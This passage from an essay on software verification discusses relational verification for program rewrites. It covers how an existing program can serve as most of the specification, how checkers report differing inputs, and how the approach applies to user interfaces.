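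The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kleppmann also expected the challenge to move to specifications, but thought that writing one would be much easier than writing a proof by hand. That may be too hopeful for a new program, but it seems about right for a rewrite, because the old program already contains most of the specification. Someone still has to choose the permitted inputs, the outputs to compare and perhaps a tolerance, but this may take only a few lines. Relational verification also addresses part of Keles's complaint. When a checker finds a real difference, it can often report an input on which the two programs differ, and anyone can run both programs on that input to confirm it.

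Keles also argues that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software gets to its users. A database has precise rules, but no formula describes a good user interface. A relational property can still help when a rewrite is supposed to leave the interface unchanged. The same clicks should then produce the same screens in both versions, and nobody has to define what makes a screen good. If the aim is to make the interface more pleasant, people can't tell from the old version whether the new one succeeds and will have to try it.
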